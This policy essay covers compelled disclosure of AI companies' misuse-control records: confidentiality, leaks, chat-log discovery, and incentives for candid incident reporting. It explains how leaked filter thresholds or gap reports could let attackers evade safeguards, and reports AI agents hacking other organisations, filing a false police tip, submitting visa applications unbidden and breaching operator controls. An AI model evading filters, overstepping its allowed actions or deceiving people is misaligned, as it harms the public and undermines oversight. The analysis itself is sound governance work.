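When several states issue a joint subpoena, a journalist or competitor could send the same public-records request to each state and would need only one to grant it. The company answering the subpoena would be wise to seek one confidentiality agreement that binds all the states, although an agreement cannot override a state's public-records law.

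California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies' reports to the state on critical incidents and internal risks from public-records requests. In the documents they must publish, developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted original for five years, and an investigator can subpoena it.

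Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it, whereas the FTC can keep its copies. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Members of the public can request EU documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in release.

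### How confidential material gets out

The FTC may give a company's records to other federal agencies and to state law enforcement, once they certify that they will keep the records confidential and use them only for law enforcement. Alabama could therefore obtain Anthropic's documents from the FTC without subpoenaing the company. Foreign agencies must meet further conditions, and in most cases must be investigating fraud, deception or similar conduct. A consumer-protection agency would meet that requirement more easily than the EU's AI Office, whose rules on systemic risk have little to do with deception.

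Congress can obtain the records from the FTC without the company's consent, and the FTC has to notify the company only if the company had marked the information confidential. Members of Congress cannot be sued or prosecuted for what they reveal in a committee or on the floor, so the company's main protection is their discretion.

Confidential material more often becomes public through lawsuits, because agencies can use what they collect as evidence. For example, OpenAI privately admitted 80 losses of control to California, and the admission ended up in the state's public complaint. Companies can ask a judge to seal court records, but judges presume that the public may read them. OpenAI and Sam Altman failed to overcome that presumption in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. She called their blanket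 request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the chats, according to CityNews.

OpenAI had also cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation as reasons to keep the logs sealed. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for this, and that the province wanted the logs opened. Her point is also useful to investigators, because a company that cites other people's privacy may be protecting itself.

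Unsealed court filings can also make internal messages public. In September 2026, unsealed filings in the news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft showed that the head of ChatGPT had written that OpenAI's products posed an "existential threat" to publishers, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. In a case about misuse controls, the public might see an engineer's message calling a filter useless.

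Leaks are rarer but harder to prevent. In July 2023 the Washington Post published the FTC's 20-page demand to OpenAI, and Altman complained that starting with a leak did not help build trust. Nobody has publicly identified the source. The leak revealed the FTC's questions but not OpenAI's answers, so it probably did little commercial damage. But if an official asks why a filter ignores a particular file format, anyone who reads the demand learns where the gap is. An attorney general who publishes subpoenas, as Alabama's did, should leave such details out.

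### Records that would help an attacker

A leaked drink recipe harms only its owner, but leaked records of a misuse control could help someone hurt other people. The risk depends on the record. A classifier's threshold alone is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know how the classifier scores messages. With both the threshold and a copy of the classifier, an attacker could test thousands of rewordings of a request on their own computer until one passed. The company would see only the final attempt, so account monitoring would probably miss it.

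A novice could learn from a detailed list of blocked topics which routes to a biological weapon the company's experts consider workable. A user could learn from referral criteria what to leave out of a chat to avoid a report to the police. Records of unfixed gaps are the most dangerous. If a document describing the hole in Anthropic's filters had leaked in the tenth month, readers could have used it to get past the filters.

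Other information would hardly help an attacker, such as the name of whoever approved an exemption, the number of reviewers on duty or the minutes of a safety committee. A company that labels everything it hands over "security-sensitive" is therefore overclaiming. Most of the danger in disclosing a gap also disappears once engineers close it, so an official can often ask for full details of past failures and a more guarded account of current ones.

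Corley drew a similar line in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Her redactions cover weapons advice but not the sexual content the plaintiffs wanted removed, because ChatGPT's replies to a self-described minor are central to the dispute. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the logs are due to be unsealed on 8 December. It also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards, which redactions aimed at weapons advice could easily miss.

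Records held on government computers can also be stolen. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings and took earnings reports to trade on before publication. The legal duty of confidentiality did not prevent the theft. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to propose arrangements under which officials never hold the most sensitive records.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs the investigator |
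|---|---|---|
| Reading room at the company | The files never leave the premises | Travel, slow work on the company's machines, and a risk that the company sees what they search for |
| Written summary | Dangerous details stay with their author | They must trust the author and cannot find what the summary omits |
| Outside expert bound to confidentiality | Only a few skilled people see the details | Fees, and reliance on an expert who may also work for the industry |
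| Redaction | Officials hold the document without its riskiest parts | Delay, and possible loss of the facts that matter |

The copyright lawsuit shows how a reading room can go wrong. OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data only in one room in San Francisco, on computers it supplied. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, describes nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. According to the motion, OpenAI also refused to install some of the requested software, and its engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one machine. This is one side's account, but an agency could still learn from it by settling in advance which software its experts may use and who can see their searches.

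Combining methods usually works better than choosing one. For example, a company could disclose when each change to a classifier's threshold was made, who approved it and why, but replace each value with "raised" or "lowered". An outside expert could then check the real numbers on site. The official would learn who weakened the filter and when, but would hold almost nothing an attacker could use.

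### Real conversations and privacy law

Planted tests cannot fully show how a monitoring system handles real users, so an auditor may need real chats, possibly millions of them. Whether US officials can compel a company to produce them depends partly on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing their contents, with exceptions such as the user's consent or a life-threatening emergency.

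If the act covers ChatGPT, a civil investigative demand may not be enough to obtain chats. The act's text lets agencies use an administrative subpoena for some stored messages if the user gets notice. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a search warrant for the contents of emails. A civil agency like the FTC cannot get a search warrant.

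OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT stores and processes users' messages much as an online storage service does, but this argument has two weaknesses. First, the act mainly protects messages on their way to someone else. ChatGPT users write to OpenAI's own product, and the recipient of a message is generally free to disclose it. Second, the rule for storage and processing services applies only if the provider may not read the data for other purposes, and OpenAI can train its models on many consumers' chats unless they opt out. In her December ruling, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal court records, so another judge could rule differently on a better-argued objection to a subpoena.

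The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also has exemptions for legal demands, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). The simplest covers only legal duties under EU or member-state law, so it would fit a request from the European Commission but not a subpoena from Alabama. For the subpoena, OpenAI would need another ground, such as the defence of a legal claim. American judges can order production anyway, as the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987). A US official could avoid most of the conflict by asking only for American users' chats.

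Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but chats are hard to make anonymous. If someone in a town of 2,400 people describes a quarrel at the local school, neighbours may recognise them even with every name removed. Privacy filters can also ruin the evidence by deleting the target, place and date, which reviewers largely rely on to judge whether a threat is credible and imminent. Replacing these details with consistent labels such as "teacher A" and "two days later" would preserve more of the meaning.

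### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

No court has yet had to settle these questions for an audit of misuse controls. The closest precedent is the copyright lawsuit against OpenAI by the New York Times and other publishers, who wanted to measure how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They first asked for 1.4 billion logs, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), and later for a sample of 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. The sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. It excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats.

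OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million chats. OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal district court. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

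*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that Stein relied on three safeguards: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that allows only the publishers' lawyers and experts to see the chats. OpenAI had compared the logs to wiretapped telephone calls. Stein replied that users had a weaker privacy interest because they had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning does not adequately address what people expect when they confide in a chatbot, but the safeguards would support the ruling without it.

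OpenAI delivered the logs on 15 December, while its objection was pending. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per chat. Wang called the number "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). The new version arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say the remaining redactions removed some of the publishers' names and web addresses, which made the logs harder to search.

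In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its logs, deleting billions of chats it had a duty to keep, and replacing more than 1.7 million of the chats chosen for the sample. OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its search ability (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on sanctions. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle much of the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

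The ruling does not bind a judge deciding whether to enforce an agency's demand, but an official could propose the same three safeguards. The sample would suit a misuse inquiry less well, because a computer can search for copied articles, but someone usually has to read a chat to judge whether the user meant harm. Leaving out deleted and temporary chats would also matter more, because a person planning an attack has good reason to delete chats or use temporary ones.

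An official should settle how personal details will be removed before the company processes millions of chats, and should ask whether a cleaned set already exists. The News Plaintiffs say that since June 2023 OpenAI had held 78 million chats with identifying details removed, more than two years before it turned over the 20 million chats.

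## Whether compulsion makes companies more or less candid

Confidentiality rules govern who can read a record after a company hands it over, but the company decides whether to create the record. Officials depend on companies to look for failures in their own controls and write down what they find. People disagree about whether subpoenas encourage companies to do this or lead them to stop.

Some expect compulsion to make companies less candid because what a company learns about its own failures can be used against it. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, observed that a company that investigates itself and finds a problem may raise the chance that a regulator finds it too, for instance through a disgruntled employee. A developer that never checks whether its contractors' chats pass through the filters has no such finding for an employee to reveal. Hoefer (2026), in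 *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, makes a similar point about AI, noting that a candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. A company that expects punishment may therefore investigate less, write less down, and send sensitive reviews through its lawyers.

Others expect companies to examine themselves honestly only if an outsider might inspect them. Searching logs takes up engineers' time, and a bad finding can delay a product, so a company that expects no inspection has little reason to look. If officials are likely to find a failure anyway, the company does better to find and report it first.

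### Factories that reported themselves

The best evidence comes from US environmental law. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for facilities that promptly disclose a violation, correct it and take steps to prevent another. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations this way between 1997 and 2003 (Toffel and Short 2007, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*).

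Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if officials had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. So were facilities with immunity from prosecution over what they reported. Pressure and leniency therefore both seemed to encourage disclosure. But another analysis of the same policy found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased its use.

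A disclosure is worth much more if the company then behaves better. In a 2008 working paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short tested whether this happened at 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years, and compared their accidental releases of toxic chemicals for up to five years afterwards. On average, the disclosers had fewer accidents and received fewer inspections. But the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records, and there was none for those with a history of violations. In the published version (Toffel and Short 2011), they concluded that regulators had used self-reports as a guide to which firms were policing themselves well.

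There are two reasons for caution. Facilities chose whether to disclose, so a new manager could have caused both the disclosure and the improvement. The accident figures also came from the facilities' own reports, so they are an imperfect test of candour.

Pfaff and Sanchirico found a more serious limitation. When they compared self-reported violations with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement, the self-reported ones were typically minor. This is partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or repeated a recent one. A similar policy for AI might cover the round of model tests that Anthropic ran three days late, but probably not a break-in at another company.

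Pressure may also work differently on AI developers. The EPA and the states inspect thousands of factories against written limits, so a factory can usually tell whether it has a violation to disclose. No US agency routinely inspects AI developers, and few rules specify what a misuse filter must catch. Because there are only a handful of developers, researchers could not repeat the matched comparison, but a single subpoena might influence the whole industry.

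### Leniency in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain, but their warning never reached the pilots who crashed. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, set up a system for reporting such close calls, and soon handed it to NASA.

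Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send safety reports to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an accidental rule violation that someone reports within ten days. This leniency does not cover crimes or accidents, or people with a violation in the previous five years.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and calls NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reporting run by a non-regulator. It attributes much of the trust in the system to NASA not regulating airlines. It also finds that few systems manage both to learn from failures and to punish them, because the prospect of a fine deters the people who know most from reporting. The aviation system's reputation does not prove that it works, however,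 and in 2004 the Government Accountability Office found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating it.

Leniency can also go badly wrong when a company is the one reporting. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines that disclose their own violations usually avoid fines. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. According to the FAA, the airline flew those aircraft on another 1,451 flights before completing the checks. An FAA supervisor had let the flights continue, and the public learned of it only after two FAA inspectors spoke out. Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

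An AI developer is more like Southwest Airlines than like a pilot, because it has lawyers, shareholders and a product to sell. NASA's reporting system also relies on anonymity, but removing the names from a report about a runaway agent would hardly hide its source, since only a few companies could have written it. Aviation's approach to close calls would work better for AI, because developers seem to have enough minor agent incidents to learn from, and a report on one need not reveal how to defeat a filter. Reports on misuse are harder to circulate, because a detailed account of how a customer got past the safeguards could help others do the same.

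### Disclosure by AI companies in 2026

The events of 2026 tested both predictions, though not under controlled conditions. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim published its own account. Anthropic, Meta and Google then said their models had also hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. OpenAI discovered some of its June incidents only in August or September. Companies seem to have found more once they had a strong reason to search.

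According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Police still criticised the delay, but a threat of punishment for late reporting would have helped only if it had made the company check its logs sooner.

The European Commission complained that it learned of some incidents from the press. Here too, companies may have concealed the incidents or, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen suggested, not known about them. ECO reported that she also said companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had had incidents.

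There is also evidence that compulsion discourages disclosure. California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in its lawsuit, and OpenAI objected to being singled out. If officials sue whichever company publishes the most, its competitors will learn to publish less. But OpenAI's candour was not the only reason it drew attention, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC took the first steps in its inquiry before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the inquiry could not have been a punishment for it.

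Overall, the year's evidence gives more support to the idea that pressure makes companies search for misuse than to the idea that fear of punishment makes them stop. But it can't show what companies chose not to write down, and a chilling effect would take time to appear, as legal departments changed what engineers put in their incident notes.

### The White House accord and federal reporting

President Trump has mostly favoured persuasion. On 29 September 2026 six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

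- internal controls to monitor models in training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any faults
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

These commitments closely resemble the first-party and third-party audits that financial companies use, but the accord sends the findings to the company's board. It sets no duty to notify a regulator and no deadline for reporting, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns,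 so candour between competitors also carries some legal risk.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, took a harder line. It called incident reporting a mandatory national security duty but named no penalty or way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. By then Anthropic had told the State Department that a test model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Stan adds that their first formal meeting, on 15 October, included no discussion of new laws or rules.

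Two days later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the task force's chair, said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due in February 2027. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports and displace some state law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It has not passed, so no federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents. State law does not cover every incident either. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

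On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It covers cases where an agent breaches its operator's controls without being told to, even if nobody outside the company is harmed, and it invites reports of near misses. Hoefer notes that the guidance does not count an event as a control incident if an adversary's instructions, such as a prompt injection, were the main cause. It therefore leaves out much misuse, though the force's planned reporting system is meant to include jailbreaks.

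The design of that system will affect how candid the reports are. The three agencies behind the guidance are NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. None of them regulates AI developers, so they could fill NASA's role. But one of the force's four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, whose agency, the FTC, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer's lawyer would probably advise saying very little until it was clear whether FTC investigators could see reports made to the force.

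### METR and the auditor's working papers

Pressure on a company's outside evaluators could discourage candour even more than pressure on the company itself. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed the agency's inquiry covers METR. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* reports that the FTC plans to seek testimony from METR's researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used METR to review incidents, so its staff may have seen logs and heard explanations that were left out of the published reports.

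METR could argue that companies will stop confiding in evaluators who may have to testify. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about accountants in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984). The IRS was examining the oil company Amerada Hess and demanded the working papers of its auditor, Arthur Young, including estimates of how much more tax the company might owe if the IRS challenged its tax positions. An appeals court had protected the papers so that companies would speak freely to their auditors.

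The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the ruling. It reasoned that a lawyer is a client's confidential adviser, but an independent auditor serves investors and the public as a "public watchdog". The justices also doubted that companies would start hiding information from their auditors, because an auditor who could not get full answers might have to qualify its opinion on the accounts, which would alarm investors.

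METR would probably lose if it claimed a special privilege for its notes, since the Court refused one to auditors, whom the law requires listed companies to hire. The justices' reassurance about candour applies less well to METR, because no US law requires OpenAI to invite it in. If METR's notes were subpoenaed, OpenAI could share less next time or invite no one.

The FTC can reduce this risk by asking the developers first, since they hold the original logs. METR's testimony would be most useful on what only its staff know, such as what OpenAI declined to show them. The tax authorities showed similar restraint by tightening their own rules on demanding auditors' papers before the Court ruled, and the justices cited this with approval.

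### Employees who raise concerns

Much of what officials know about failed controls comes from employees, and Alabama's subpoena puts those employees in an awkward position. It asked for the names of everyone who had raised a safety concern, less than three weeks after 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. The Next Web suggested that the two documents work together, and they could, because officials who know who complained can notice if one of those people loses their job.

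But OpenAI would have to compile the list first, perhaps from complaints scattered across chats and tickets that no manager had ever collected. Its lawyers and executives would then have a single document naming the company's internal critics, which could deter others from speaking up. Alabama could get much of the benefit by asking for each complaint with a code in place of the name, along with what the company did about it. It could then ask for particular names, or invite employees to contact the state directly.

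Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees. Developers may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a breach of SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The ban on punishment might not cover an engineer in the billing department who noticed that contractors' chats were bypassing the filters.

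SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so it would probably not have helped the three employees OpenAI fired and accused of sharing confidential information with such evaluators. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees and reports to any government agency, but the employee must reasonably believe that the company broke a law, which is hard to argue when the concern is a badly chosen threshold.

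Federal law also protects employees of public companies who report securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about safeguards. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A US Senate bill introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers who report dangers even if no law has been broken, but it does not appear to have passed.

### Safe harbours and a limited privilege

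A safe harbour rule spares a company some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes testing safe harbours to encourage candid early reports. It pairs them with mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigations of serious incidents. The strongest objection is that a company could use a report to gain protection for a failure that was about to become public anyway, or could report a failure and then let it continue, as Southwest did.

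The EPA's policy offers a partial answer by excluding violations that a facility discloses only after a regulator or a private plaintiff was likely to find them. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July would probably not qualify under that test, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack. Anthropic's report on the visa applications might qualify, if the State Department had not already noticed them.

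*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages for participating in good faith. A weakness of the deposit is that judging good faith requires the information a dishonest company would withhold.

The FTC can offer companies little protection from liability in exchange for candour, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Developers have more to fear from state attorneys general and private lawsuits, and only legislation could shield them from those. Congress would then be encouraging candour by limiting victims' claims. The families in Tumbler Ridge, for example, might lose a claim because OpenAI had filed a report.

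Aviation law has a narrower rule that would do much less harm to victims' lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use its final accident reports as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would keep a company's analysis of its own failure out of court but let plaintiffs use the logs. However, plaintiffs may need that analysis to make sense of thousands of log entries. It might, for example, include an admission that nobody had checked the filters for months.

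A limited privilege for self-audits would protect a company's own tests from investigators as well as plaintiffs. Congress has created one for lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can test itself for discrimination, for instance by sending in pairs of fake applicants who differ only in race, and keep the results private. It must correct any violations the test reveals, and it loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. The privilege does not cover its ordinary loan files.

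An equivalent privilege for AI would protect the planted tests that a developer runs on its misuse controls, but not its logs, case files or decisions. Companies might run many more planted tests if bad results could not be used in lawsuits. But the privilege would also withhold some of the best evidence of whether a control works from officials, who cannot easily recreate the tests later because the company may have replaced the model and its filters. A legislature could reduce that loss by granting the privilege only to companies that keep the tested model and its settings, so that investigators could run their own tests.
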